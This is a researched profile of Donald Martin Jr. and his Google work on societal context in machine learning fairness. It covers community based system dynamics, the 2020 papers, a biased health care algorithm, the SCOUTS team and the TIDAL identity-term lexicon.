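# Donald Martin Jr.: career and research on societal context at Google

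## Career before Google and the move into societal issues

Donald Martin Jr. is a technical program manager who joined Google in 2017 and later headed Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions (SCOUTS), a team in the company's research division. He works on unfairness in machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples. Much of the research on that subject concerns data and algorithms, but Martin focuses on an earlier stage, when developers decide what problem they are solving. In two 2020 papers, and in later articles and talks, he argues that developers often get this wrong because they know too little about the societal context of their products, meaning the social, cultural, historical, political and economic circumstances in which people build and use a technology. He wants the people who live with a problem to help define it, and he has spent years promoting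 system dynamics, a modelling method they can use to do so.

### Before Google

Little is on record about Martin's working life before 2017. The main source is *Donald Martin, Jr*, a short profile on the website of Data for Black Lives (D4BL), a US organisation of activists, organisers and engineers that uses data science to improve the lives of Black people. The profile credits him with "C-level" experience in technology, meaning experience in executive posts whose titles begin with "chief". It also describes him as having built and led IT and systems engineering organisations, and as having developed products and automated business processes using quality management, the practice of finding and removing the causes of error in an organisation's work.

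No known biography gives his education, his earlier employers or the dates of those jobs. The profile has no dates either, but his known posts at Google are all in program management and research, so he presumably ran technology departments before he joined. The earliest available evidence of his interest in social problems comes from his time at Google.

### Trust and Safety

Martin's first post at Google was in its Trust and Safety organisation, whose staff write and enforce the rules for what people may do with a product and deal with fraud, harassment and other abuse. A technical program manager runs projects involving several teams by setting the schedule, tracking which teams are waiting for others, and warning of likely delays. The engineers usually report to someone else, so the job takes a good deal of persuasion.

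Martin told Jean-Baptiste that his assignment was to help Google understand the societal issues that affect its users. Their interview, *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact*, was for Google's product inclusion team and concerned a conference in January 2019. Others in the organisation did related work, including Jamila Smith-Loud, a user researcher in Trust and Safety who had come from a civil rights nonprofit in Los Angeles. Her research helped to shape how Google applied its principles on fairness, according to Reeve's *Building fairness, trust and safety into machine learning*.

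Machine learning fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others, and why. Jamaal Sebastian-Barnes, a program manager who worked on fairness at Google AI and was interviewed with Martin, mentioned two of its routine tasks: checking data sets for sources of bias and testing whether a model performs unequally. For example, a model for detecting a disease might miss 5% of cases among white patients and 15% among Black patients. A single accuracy figure for all patients would hide this difference, so a fairness researcher calculates the error rate for each group and then looks for the cause.

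Sometimes bias comes from the designers' mistaken assumptions rather than from the data or the model. Martin (2023), in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, gives the example of a widely used health care algorithm meant to identify patients with the most complex needs for special programmes. The designers believed that complex illness raises spending on care in every population, so they used spending as a proxy variable, a measurable stand-in for need. But Black patients with complex needs did not always spend more, because they had poor access to care and biased diagnosis missed some of their illnesses. As a result, the model was biased against them. The spending records may have been perfectly accurate, and testing how well the model predicted spending would not have revealed the designers' mistake.

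Martin had begun looking for a remedy before researchers reported that bias in the journal *Science* in 2019. Soon after joining Google, he went to the first D4BL conference to meet people who worked where data science, community organising and social justice overlap. He told Jean-Baptiste that at the conference he realised the attendees could benefit from a method for analysing the complex problems they were trying to solve, and he had one in mind.

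### System dynamics and its community based form

System dynamics is a way of describing and simulating problems in which causes and effects form loops, often with long delays. Jay W. Forrester developed it at MIT in the 1950s. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), one of Martin's two papers that year, describes how Forrester, who had worked on control systems and early aircraft simulators, took up a challenge to see whether that experience could help explain supply chains that baffled their own managers. A shopkeeper, for example, may order more goods when the shelves start emptying. Delivery takes weeks, so the shopkeeper orders again as the shelves keep emptying, and then everything arrives at once. The glut comes from the shopkeeper's own sensible ordering rule combined with the delivery delay.

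Modellers usually begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect the variables. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, amplifies any change and is called reinforcing, while a loop with an odd number counteracts the change and is called balancing.

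A stock and flow diagram goes further and can be turned into equations. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, and flows are the rates that fill or drain them. Household wealth, the subject that Martin's workshop would take up, makes a convenient example. In its barest form:

wealth next year = wealth this year + saving + (rate of return × wealth this year)

The last term creates a reinforcing loop because wealth earns returns, which add to wealth. If two families start with $10,000 and $100,000, save nothing more and earn 5% a year, they have about $16,300 and $162,900 after ten years. The gap between them grows from $90,000 to about $146,600, although both families behaved the same way. A serious model would add wages, debt, inheritance and house prices, each with its own loops, and simulation becomes useful then because the results are too hard to predict by intuition.

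Forrester took the method from companies to cities in the book *Urban Dynamics*, the first attempt to model a social system in this way. According to *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, criticism of this work led the field towards group model building, in which people with different views of a problem construct the model together. Community based system dynamics (CBSD) grew out of that tradition. Martin's other 2020 paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, says that CBSD differs from other approaches because stakeholders learn to draw the model themselves instead of answering questions for a specialist who draws it.

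In 2019 Martin saw two uses for this. Communities would be able to describe their own problems without an intermediary, and the resulting models would give Google's product managers and user researchers better information about what people need. These aims are compatible but different. A neighbourhood group may want a model to help it make its case to a city council, while a company wants to know what to build. A company that collects the models and gives little back is still treating community members as informants, though with a more sophisticated method. Martin seems to have been aware of this, and by 2023 was asking for methods of drawing on community expertise that are "participatory" and "non-extractive".

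### The learning lab and the MIT workshop

D4BL's co-founder, Yeshimabeit Milner, agreed to let Martin organise a system dynamics workshop at the organisation's second annual conference. Martin and some Google colleagues first consulted community organisers, who persuaded them that the teachers had to share the lived experience of the attendees. So in November 2018 they held a learning lab in system dynamics for about 15 people, some of them Google employees. The participants planned and delivered the workshop two months later.

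The conference ran from 11 to 14 January 2019 at the MIT Media Lab and had more than 400 participants. Google was the lead sponsor, and Sebastian-Barnes managed the sponsorship. The workshop taught CBSD and focused on the wealth gap.

Nearly all of this comes from Jean-Baptiste's interviews with colleagues, in an article that ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Google. The article doesn't give the number of people who attended the workshop or assess what they learned. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023), a paper on health algorithms that Martin co-wrote, provides better evidence of a lasting effect. Its text, which dates from June 2020, reports that a group of conference participants who wanted to become capable modellers kept meeting every month after the workshop.

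The choice of teachers followed from a view Martin expressed to Jean-Baptiste: "We need to rethink what it means to be an 'expert'". He said that Black communities know a great deal about the factors behind society's problems, and that this knowledge is worth as much in building AI products as the skill of a data scientist or software engineer who has no direct experience of the issues. The health care algorithm supports his view, because a patient who had put off seeing a doctor for lack of money or trust could have explained to the designers why spending was a poor measure of need.

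Experience also has limits, because people know the effects that reach them better than distant causes, such as the formula a bank uses to price loans. Two members of the same community can also hold opposite theories about the same problem. System dynamics helps somewhat. A diagram shows every assumed cause so that others can dispute it, and a simulation may show that a theory fails to produce the pattern it was supposed to explain. These benefits gave Martin a reason to want a modelling method and not just a listening exercise.

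Getting the method into a technology company's daily work was harder than teaching it. Martin writes that community groups can learn the basics and start on causal loop diagrams within two hours. But Martin's conference slides, *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)* (2025), quote an experienced product manager at a large technology company who had attended a workshop. The manager said in May 2019 that they loved the approach and thought it could transform product management, but that the tools were too expensive and too hard to use, and that training a team would take too much effort. This was one person's opinion, but Martin evidently took it seriously enough to show it to system dynamics specialists six years later.

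### Posts from 2019 to 2026

At the time of the 2019 interview, Martin was a Technical Program Manager in the Global Product Policy part of Trust and Safety, where he focused on the societal impact of AI. An undated announcement from the System Dynamics Society, the field's professional association, lists him as Senior Staff Technical Program Manager and Social Impact Technology Strategist. He probably held that title between the interview and his first dated appearance as head of SCOUTS. The announcement was for a panel on the ethics of using data to model structural racism, with Martin and Kristian Lum of the University of Pennsylvania as the speakers. The organisers worried that heavy reliance on data could carry racial bias into models built with system dynamics, the method Martin recommends to software developers.

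By 20 July 2023 he was Technical Program Manager and Head of SCOUTS at Google Research, and he wrote for the division's blog under that title. No source found so far gives the date he moved there from Trust and Safety. A few weeks after 20 July, he spoke at a workshop on algorithms and fairness at SLMath, a mathematics institute in California. His talk, available as SLMath's *Epistemic Uncertainty, the AI Problem Understanding Gap* (2023), was about what developers don't know about the problems they take on. He also organised a closed working group with David Kinney of Yale and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Causation complexity cognition and representation for responsible AI*, the group's question was how much detail a representation of society needs, since too little leads to unfair systems and too much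 makes the representation unworkable.

The most recent evidence of Martin at Google is *SYMBIOSIS* (2025), a March paper on using generative AI to make systems thinking easier to learn, which lists him at Google Research. On 6 August 2025 he gave a talk on a similar theme at the International System Dynamics Conference, where he was listed under the Global Institute for the Learning Society. This suggests that he had left Google by that summer, but no announcement of his departure or description of the institute has been found.

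Martin may have co-written *Modeling the “Surgical Trap”*, a study of chronic pain in retired National Football League players. It appears in the System Dynamics Society's *Conference Proceedings* (2026), from a July meeting in Delft, under the names Chad Evans, Donald Martin and John Ansah. The listing gives no affiliations and the name is common, so this Donald Martin may be somebody else, though the method is certainly the one Martin Jr. uses. According to the abstract, former players drew causal loop diagrams from their own experience, and the researchers matched the players' words to individual loops before turning the diagrams into a simulation of the first twelve years after a career ends. In early runs, a single loop, in which repeated surgery for pain does permanent damage, accounted for 82% of the model's behaviour by the twelfth year. The researchers had yet to calibrate the model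 against a health study of real players or ask the men who drew the diagrams whether the results looked right.

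## The 2020 papers and their authors

Martin wrote both 2020 papers with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Andrew Smart of Google, Jill Kuhlberg of the firm System Stars, and William Isaac of DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The shorter paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, is six pages long and appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It concerns problem formulation, the step in which developers turn a broad goal into a task they can train a system to do. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* is longer and more theoretical, and includes a simulation of a lending business.

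### The co-authors

Prabhakaran works on language technology, software that processes speech and text. According to Tech Policy Press' *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, he earned his doctorate at Columbia, did postdoctoral work at Stanford, and used language technology to study online abuse, incivility at work and racial disparities in policing.

Kuhlberg is the system dynamics specialist. The Data for Black Lives page *Jill Kuhlberg* lists her as co-director of System Stars. During her doctorate at the Brown School, she was a research associate at the Social System Design Lab, where she helped teach group model building. The workshop paper cites a 2019 study she co-wrote, on the needs of Latino families in a public housing development, as one of the earlier uses of CBSD.

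Smart had a background in anthropology, philosophy and cognitive science. He had held research jobs at Twitter, Novartis and Honeywell Aerospace, and MINT Lab's page about him mentions work on medical device safety and human factors in aviation.

Isaac has a doctorate in political science from Michigan State. Before DeepMind he was a research consultant for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose work truth commissions and international tribunals have used, according to HRDAG's *William Isaac*. At DeepMind he was on the Ethics and Society team, according to an announcement by HRDAG (2021). He and Kristian Lum published an article on predictive policing in 2016, which the researchers who exposed the biased health care algorithm cited as describing a similar fault in police software. The software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police were looking.

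No published account describes how the five came to work together. The closest documented link is between Martin and Kuhlberg. Kuhlberg and colleagues report that their joint paper with Martin on health algorithms grew out of the 2019 workshop. The five also did not state who wrote which part of the 2020 papers.

### From health need to health spending

Martin and his co-authors see two common faults in problem formulation. Developers often choose machine learning before studying the problem, and most of its methods use snapshots of data, which leave out feedback and delay. Decision-makers such as product managers, analysts and engineers also tend to lack experience of the lives their product will affect.

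In the workshop paper they illustrate this with the biased health care algorithm. They trace its error to health systems' assumption that the special programmes, which offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments, would lower overall costs as well as improve care. The developers then chose to predict spending.

That choice depended on a causal theory, the paper's term for a person's belief about what causes a problem and how the causes affect one another. In this case, the mistaken belief was that illness alone determines what patients spend. As a result, the software underestimated Black patients' needs and kept many of them out of the programmes.

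Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had measured the harm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk scores reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. In a simulation where Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

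The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that these findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias.

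### Would patients have prevented the error?

Martin and his co-authors write that equitable participation by Black people with experience of the US health care system would "likely" have averted the outcome. They don't test this claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could after the fact. The case contains evidence on both sides.

Some of the evidence supports the 2020 papers. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons why Black patients spend less: transport, the demands of jobs and children, mistrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice. Patients face these obstacles themselves and could have described them.

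Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients generated lower costs at the same level of need, so developers who missed the published evidence might have ignored a patient panel too. There were also good reasons to predict spending. It was well measured, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. Patients who objected would have had to argue against an industry standard and the customer's aim of saving money.

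The eventual repair did not depend on patients either, as far as the published account shows. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted total cost, and 26.7% when they predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to try a measure that combined health with cost. In the national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores, and the new measure cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

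Statistical tools may now catch this kind of mistake earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method its developers applied to the same case. They used a race-balanced sample of 1,024 records, about 3% of the available data, to determine which of three outcomes would produce the least bias. However, the method can only choose among outcomes somebody has already thought to record. A patient might have suggested one that is missing from insurance claims, such as the appointments people needed but never made.

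Participation would probably have raised the right question before the product was in use. Whether it would have changed the product depends on whether anyone with authority had to act on the answer, so "likely" seems too strong.

Smart later returned to the case in an abstract on Google Research's *Andrew Smart* page. He argues that methods for inspecting a model cannot fully explain its output in this case, because part of the explanation lies in the structure of society.

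### Agents, precepts and artifacts

The "abstraction boundary" in the title of *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* is the line between what designers represent in their system and what they leave out. Fairness researchers had often complained that designers leave out society, but they used vague terms for what was missing, such as "the broader context". Martin and his co-authors wanted a definition precise enough to use.

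They borrow one from the theory of complex adaptive systems. Such a system has many parts that respond to one another and change their own rules as they go, while no part knows the state of the whole. Ant colonies are a standard example, and the sociologist Walter Buckley described society in this way in 1968. The paper divides the system into three kinds of element:

- Agents take in information and act on it. A person is an agent, and so are a company, a thermostat and a machine learning system.
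- Precepts are the internal rules that drive and constrain an agent. In people they include beliefs, values and stereotypes.
- Artifacts are what agents produce, including buildings, laws, data and software.

Precepts shape behaviour, behaviour produces artifacts, and the artifacts people encounter shape their precepts. In the health care case, the designers' belief about spending is a precept and the risk score is an artifact. A doctor who sees a low score may conclude that the patient is fairly well and offer less care. Next year's spending will then be low too, and the records will seem to confirm the score.

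Data sets are artifacts in this scheme, so a team that audits only its data examines the results of people's beliefs but not the beliefs themselves. The paper recommends starting with four kinds of precept, which are perceived needs, perceived problems, causal theories, and goals and strategies. For example, some courts buy software to predict which defendants will miss their hearings. Such a court perceives a need for better release decisions, and the problem is how far its current decisions fall short. If officials believe defendants miss hearings because they are irresponsible, they may buy a risk score. A defendant's family may believe the cause is a missed bus or a lack of child care, and would spend the money on reminders and transport.

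Every such theory is incomplete, according to the paper, because nobody can see the whole system or keep track of its feedback loops and delays unaided. Product development adds to the problem in four ways. The teams that fund and own products lack diversity, they treat the product as separate from the society that will react to it, they leave their causal theories unspoken, and they exclude people the product affects indirectly. Martin and his co-authors treat the lack of diversity as outside the paper's scope and address the other three.

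Their remedy is "collaborative causal theory formation". The product team writes down its own theory of the problem, compares it with those of other people involved, and works with them to combine the theories into a fuller one. This should happen while the team is still deciding what to build, including whether to use machine learning at all. They propose system dynamics, and CBSD in particular, as the method.

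### The lending model

To show what the method can reveal, Martin and his co-authors built a small model of a lender that relies on credit scores. The model's causal loop diagram has two loops. In the reinforcing loop, borrowers who make their payments raise their group's average score, which brings the group more loans and so more payments. In the balancing loop, defaults lower the average score, which reduces the number of loans and therefore later defaults. The diagram also marks a delay between repaying a debt and getting a better score. Directed acyclic graphs, the causal diagrams more common in machine learning, cannot contain loops.

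The stock and flow diagram turns this into quantities. Borrowers are one stock and the average credit score is another. The number of borrowers at time t is

O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt

where O₀ is the number at the start, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they finish paying them off, and f the rate at which they default. The rate of paying off is

p = O · x / y

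where x is the probability that a borrower repays and y is the average length of a loan.

In a made-up example, 1,000 borrowers have ten-year loans and a repayment probability of 0.8. Then p is 1,000 × 0.8 / 10, or 80 people a year. If the other 20% default at the same pace, 20 people default each year. If 150 people also receive new loans that year and the rates hold steady, the number of borrowers grows by 50 in the first year. With a repayment probability of 0.6, 60 people pay off their loans each year and 40 default. If those loans last twenty years, yearly defaults fall to 20, but 40% of the borrowers still default eventually.

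The simulation in the paper covers 20 years. At year 10 the lender either halves the credit score it requires or gives longer loans to people with lower scores. Both changes increase profits by almost the same amount, so a lender looking only at profit would have little reason to prefer either.

The authors then split the borrowers into Group A, with a repayment probability of 0.8, and Group B, with 0.6. Both start with an average score of 550. When the lender halves the required score, Group A's average rises and Group B falls further behind. Longer loans raise both groups' scores because defaults come more slowly and borrowers have more time to build up their scores through monthly payments. Group B gains more, although a gap remains.

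Martin and his co-authors conclude that the lower requirement harms Group B, but their own results make this doubtful. They report almost identical scores with the lower requirement and with no change, so Group B would have fallen behind anyway. Their results better support the finding that longer loans help and a lower requirement makes little difference, though this holds only in a deliberately simple model. In that model, the supply of applicants never runs out, people who default disappear from the system, and a single fixed probability stands in for income, education and everything else that affects repayment.

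A real member of Group B might begin by asking why the probability is 0.6. Martin and his co-authors recognise that what to measure is open to dispute, and they ask whether the model should track credit scores or people's financial well-being. A longer loan can improve a score and still cost the borrower more in interest. In system dynamics, a graph called the "reference mode" settles such questions. It shows how the problem has developed, where people want it to go and the gap between the two. Martin and his co-authors want the people affected to help draw it, because it determines what the rest of the model is about.

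### Objections and later work

Critics have long objected that a system dynamics model reproduces the opinions of whoever built it. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* reports that Forrester faced this criticism after *Urban Dynamics*. Critics said his model of cities promoted the assumptions and worldviews of Forrester and his collaborators, and neglected other political views and people with experience of city life. The lending model is open to the same objection, since the paper describes no borrowers helping to build it.

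CBSD offers a good reply on method, since the people affected build the model themselves. But they may disagree too deeply to produce one combined theory. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2025) also combines system dynamics with machine learning, and stresses that Americans divide politically over why racial disparities exist, with some blaming unjust institutions and others blaming individual choices. Lam draws the rival beliefs as separate causal graphs so that policymakers on each side can examine the trade-offs. That seems more realistic than expecting a workshop to merge those beliefs.

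Two of Martin's co-authors, Isaac and Prabhakaran, later examined the limits of participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) supports participatory methods and cites the workshop paper as an example of "joint problem formulation", but warns that a company's consultation cannot replace democratic decisions on matters of public concern. The worst-off people are the least likely to attend, because they lack time, literacy or the right contacts. Those who do attend have the burden of learning enough about the technology to question it. The benefits, such as confidence and new skills, are slow to appear and hard to measure.

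Their greatest worry is that companies will take what communities produce and give little back. As a counterexample, they describe a Māori project in New Zealand. In 2018, its participants recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language over ten days. The community then refused to share the recordings with companies and set its own rules for using them.

Birhane and colleagues also distinguish three purposes of participation: improving an algorithm, improving a design process, and "collective exploration", in which a community sets the agenda and may reject the product. CBSD could serve either of the last two. A product team that invites residents to a planning session is using it to improve a design process, while a neighbourhood that models its own housing problem is using it for collective exploration.

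The 2020 authors anticipated part of this. They wrote that communities must be partners, not "mere informants", and that a precise model of a group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit that group. They also admitted they had not worked out how a global company could use these methods at scale, or how a model should represent race and gender. In *SYMBIOSIS*, which cites the abstraction boundary paper, Martin addressed the difficulty of learning systems thinking.

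More recent critics of the participatory AI field as a whole place more weight on power. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the charge of "participation washing", in which designers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *ONION* (2025) reports the related idea of a "participatory ceiling", a limit that unequal power places on people's involvement in large AI models. *Participatory AI* (2025) includes the argument that communities sometimes need tools for resisting a system, because participation may achieve little when designers hold most of the power.

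*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) takes the criticism furthest. It argues that researchers keep finding the same gap between real and token participation, and keep proposing better procedures without explaining why the gap persists. Even a binding requirement to consult people can leave an institution in charge of what counts as input. This applies to the 2020 proposal, in which Martin and his co-authors suggest putting the community's causal theory into the product requirements document, the specification engineers work from. The company writes that document, and nothing in either paper would oblige it to keep the parts it dislikes.

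## The SCOUTS team and its work with communities and products

SCOUTS, the team Martin headed at Google Research, took up the ideas of the 2020 papers. Its founding date is not on record, but it existed by the end of 2022, when Google described it as a "research initiative" in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. In a July 2023 post, Martin wrote that SCOUTS had worked with marginalised communities on system dynamics "since its inception", citing a project that began in 2019. He was in Trust and Safety in 2019, so either the team started there or he was counting earlier work. The post and his Data for Black Lives profile call him the team's head, but neither calls him its founder.

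The team belonged to Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, the Google Research group that puts the company's ethical principles for AI into technical practice. In his post, Martin thanked "everyone in SCOUTS" but named no one. Probable members include Emmanuel Klu and Sameer Sethi, who later wrote *SYMBIOSIS* with him, and Héctor Pérez Urbina, a knowledge engineer who had worked on the database of facts behind Google's search results. The Computer History Museum's *Héctor Pérez Urbina* describes his job as producing "trustworthy societal context knowledge", a phrase from the SCOUTS mission statement.

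It is unclear whether the team still exists. Martin, Klu and Sethi were all at Google Research in March 2025, but Martin seems to have left within months. The team's page on the Google Research site is undated. It explains the mission with the premise that anyone who wants a system to respect a society's norms and avoid its biases must first know what those norms and biases are.

### The problem understanding chasm

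In his 2023 post, Martin called the obstacle to this the "problem understanding chasm". Much of what matters about society is qualitative, disputed and changing, so it is hard to quantify. Developers without the tools to handle it tend to leave it out and work with what they can count. People who live with the problem often understand it deeply, but in a form that developers can't readily use. For example, the developers of a cancer screening tool may see that few women from one district attend appointments, while the women know the clinic closes before their shifts end.

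Martin wrote that bridging the chasm requires a framework for organising knowledge about society and a way to draw on communities' expertise without exploiting them. For the first, SCOUTS used the agents, precepts and artifacts from the 2020 paper. Martin considered precepts, such as people's causal theories, the most important of the three. For the second, the team chose CBSD.

Martin wanted developers to have community-validated knowledge "at their fingertips" and hoped eventually to produce it on a global scale. Making this knowledge easy to consult and reuse can conflict with keeping it community-validated, because the people who drew a stored diagram aren't there to object when a developer misreads it or applies it to a different town. Martin left open how to collect causal theories ethically and turn them into structured knowledge.

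A few weeks later, he connected the chasm to safety in his talk at the mathematics institute SLMath. According to the abstract published by SLMath, developers' epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to missing knowledge rather than chance) is a significant risk in fields such as health care.

Good predictions do not rule out this kind of uncertainty, as the health care algorithm showed. That example supports Martin's view that safety depends on knowledge of society, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has to be in diagrams or a database, since a few good interviews might sometimes be enough.

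### The health diagnostics study

Martin's main example of bridging the chasm grew out of the D4BL workshop of January 2019. Seventy people attended, and ten community facilitators led them in small groups. Some participants wanted to continue, so three organisers arranged monthly video calls about racial bias in medical algorithms. The modelling ran from September 2019 to January 2020. Kuhlberg, Martin, Irene Headen of Drexel University and Ellis Ballard of Washington University in St. Louis described it in a paper for the 2020 System Dynamics Society conference. They did not name the organisers or explain Martin's part.

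The organisers held four 90-minute community calls, with two to six participants on each. Eight people took part in total, and only one attended every call. The participants worked in fields such as public health, education, environmental justice and technology. The organisers did not record participants' race, a surprising omission in a study of racial bias that relies on their experience.

Between the calls, the organisers met by themselves to build the model, choosing its equations and starting values. This falls short of Martin's description of CBSD, in which communities model their problems "directly without intermediaries".

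Even so, the participants changed what the model was about. The organisers had started with the accuracy of a diagnostic algorithm, the usual focus of news coverage. On the first call, participants chose instead to measure the share of people developing a condition who get effective treatment. Kuhlberg and colleagues summarise the problem with the early versions as "Where are the people?" This change is the best evidence in Martin's published work that participation can change how a problem is formulated.

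The finished model represents how people with a condition such as cancer move through screening, diagnosis and treatment. An algorithm detects some cases and misses others. Trust in medical care affects whether people go for screening, whether they start treatment, and whether they seek a second opinion when symptoms persist after a negative result. Successful treatment raises trust, so each of these decisions is part of a reinforcing loop. More screening with an imperfect algorithm also produces more missed cases, and the resulting deaths reduce trust, which creates a balancing loop.

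The participants talked at length about where trust comes from. In response, the organisers gave the model one stock for remembered successes and another for remembered deaths that people blame on poor care. Trust depends partly on the balance between them:

share of good memories = successes remembered / (successes remembered + deaths remembered)

Participants felt that bad experiences stay with people longer, so in the model deaths take twice as long to forget as successes. Suppose a community sees 100 successes and 100 deaths each year, and each year forgets a fifth of the successes it remembers and a tenth of the deaths. Its memory settles at 500 successes and 1,000 deaths, so successes make up only a third of what it remembers, even though they were half of what happened.

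The simulation had two groups, representing Black and White Americans. The Black group began with more remembered deaths and less trust, to reflect wrongs such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. It also had lower insurance coverage and less access to treatment. Each run covered 20 years, and a new policy took effect in year five.

The first policy increased the screening rate by 15%, but it raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%, and trust hardly changed. The second was a publicity campaign about successful treatment, which made good memories last eight years instead of five. Its effect on treatment over the 20 years was only slightly better, but trust rose much more, and treatment was still increasing at the end. When the modellers ran the simulation for another 20 years, the gain for Black Americans reached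 5%.

The third policy was to keep collecting training data from screened patients until the algorithm seemed accurate enough. This worked better when developers decided to stop based on average accuracy rather than on each group's accuracy separately, because they learn of a missed case only if the patient returns. Suppose the algorithm examines 100 sick people from each group and misses 20 Black patients and 10 White patients. If 5 of those Black patients and 8 of the White patients come back, the algorithm appears to work better for Black patients, and developers would stop collecting data from Black patients first. This warning doesn't depend on the model's exact numbers, and it is useful because comparing error rates by group is a basic test in fairness research.

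Martin wrote in 2023 that the project's diagram pointed to trust as the "key lever" for increasing screening. The simulation partly supports this, since publicity had a more lasting effect than extra screening. But the modellers themselves chose where trust entered the model, treated insurance and the availability of treatment as fixed inputs, and left out the quality of treatment. They reported no test of better access to care, which might have achieved more than publicity. The publicity campaign also raised trust without improving care, which is a doubtful benefit if patients have good reasons to be wary.

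Martin's account also had a different emphasis from the paper's. He presented the project as a response to the shortage of training data from marginalised groups, in which trust leads to screening, which produces data. The participants had moved the model away from that question, and Kuhlberg and colleagues concluded that better algorithms alone would do little for the health of some groups. A shortage of data is a natural problem for a technology company to work on, and in his account it seems to have replaced the problem the participants chose.

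The model remains a hypothesis. Kuhlberg and colleagues used empirical figures where they had them, but they modelled no particular disease and had no historical trend to reproduce. They argue that existing records are a poor check because the same racial bias affects them. This is fair, but it also makes such a model hard to refute. They assumed that developers learn from an algorithm's results in use, which they call "optimistic at best". More realistically, developers meet a fixed standard and the algorithm stays in service until a better one replaces it. The study did not involve an actual diagnostic product.

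### Perspective API and TIDAL

Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, is the only product known to have used SCOUTS's work. It comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology to counter threats to open societies. The API's users have included the *New York Times* and *Le Monde*.

Toxicity models often penalise harmless mentions of minority groups because the words for those groups appear often in abusive comments. For example, Croak (2023) writes in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that a model may wrongly give "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian" different scores. Developers can reduce the problem by adding harmless sentences with such words to the training data, but they need a good list of the words.

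SCOUTS supplied Jigsaw with data from its Societal Context Repository. The repository contained terms in several languages for categories such as ethnicity, religion, age, gender and sexual orientation, with the identity and connotations attached to each. According to Google, Jigsaw used it to supplement and balance data before training its Perspective models. This added newer terms, increased the number covered and made the process easier to scale. Croak, a vice president at Google Research, wrote that such data could "significantly reduce unintended biases". Neither Google nor Croak gives figures for how much Perspective changed.

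*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) introduced a related resource called TIDAL, a lexicon of about 15,000 English identity terms and their variants. The terms cover race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and gender. An earlier list that Perspective used had 50 terms. TIDAL contains the same kind of information as the repository and probably came from the same work, but Klu and Sethi tested it on public data sets, not on the live Perspective service.

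They started with public sources, including United Nations population tables and glossaries from LGBTQ organisations. Language experts and other contributors then added variants and misspellings, and recorded whether each term was pejorative and whether it had other meanings. "Black", for instance, is also a colour. Klu and Sethi built software to find these terms in text and tested it on a public collection of online comments. The best version scored about 92% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed terms and false alarms. Simple word matching scored 91%, and filters meant to exclude other meanings made the software miss more real identity terms.

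The software helped people label comments. Klu and Sethi asked annotators to identify the groups mentioned in 337 comments, and gave some of them the software's suggestions from simple matching. With the suggestions, agreement rose from about 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the typical time for each judgement fell from 82.5 seconds to 45.5. They also copied Perspective's toxicity labelling task with 298 comments, and found that agreement about toxicity rose by 14% when annotators saw the group and connotation of each term. Greater agreement doesn't always mean better labels, because annotators may just follow a hint that a word is pejorative. Klu and Sethi recognised that the added context could bias judgements.

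Results for the models were mixed. One experiment measured how often a toxicity model's classification changed when an identity term was removed. Klu and Sethi trained new versions of the model to reduce these changes, using either the TIDAL lexicon or a short keyword list. By their measure, classifications changed 0.08 percentage points more often with the TIDAL version than with the original model, and 0.37 points more often with the keyword version, so neither was more consistent overall. But both reduced the changes for terms for homosexuality, TIDAL by 0.74 points and the keyword list by 0.30.

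In another experiment, they used TIDAL to generate extra training examples with different identity terms. This produced the most accurate model and the most equal performance across groups, although the test used artificial sentences made from templates.

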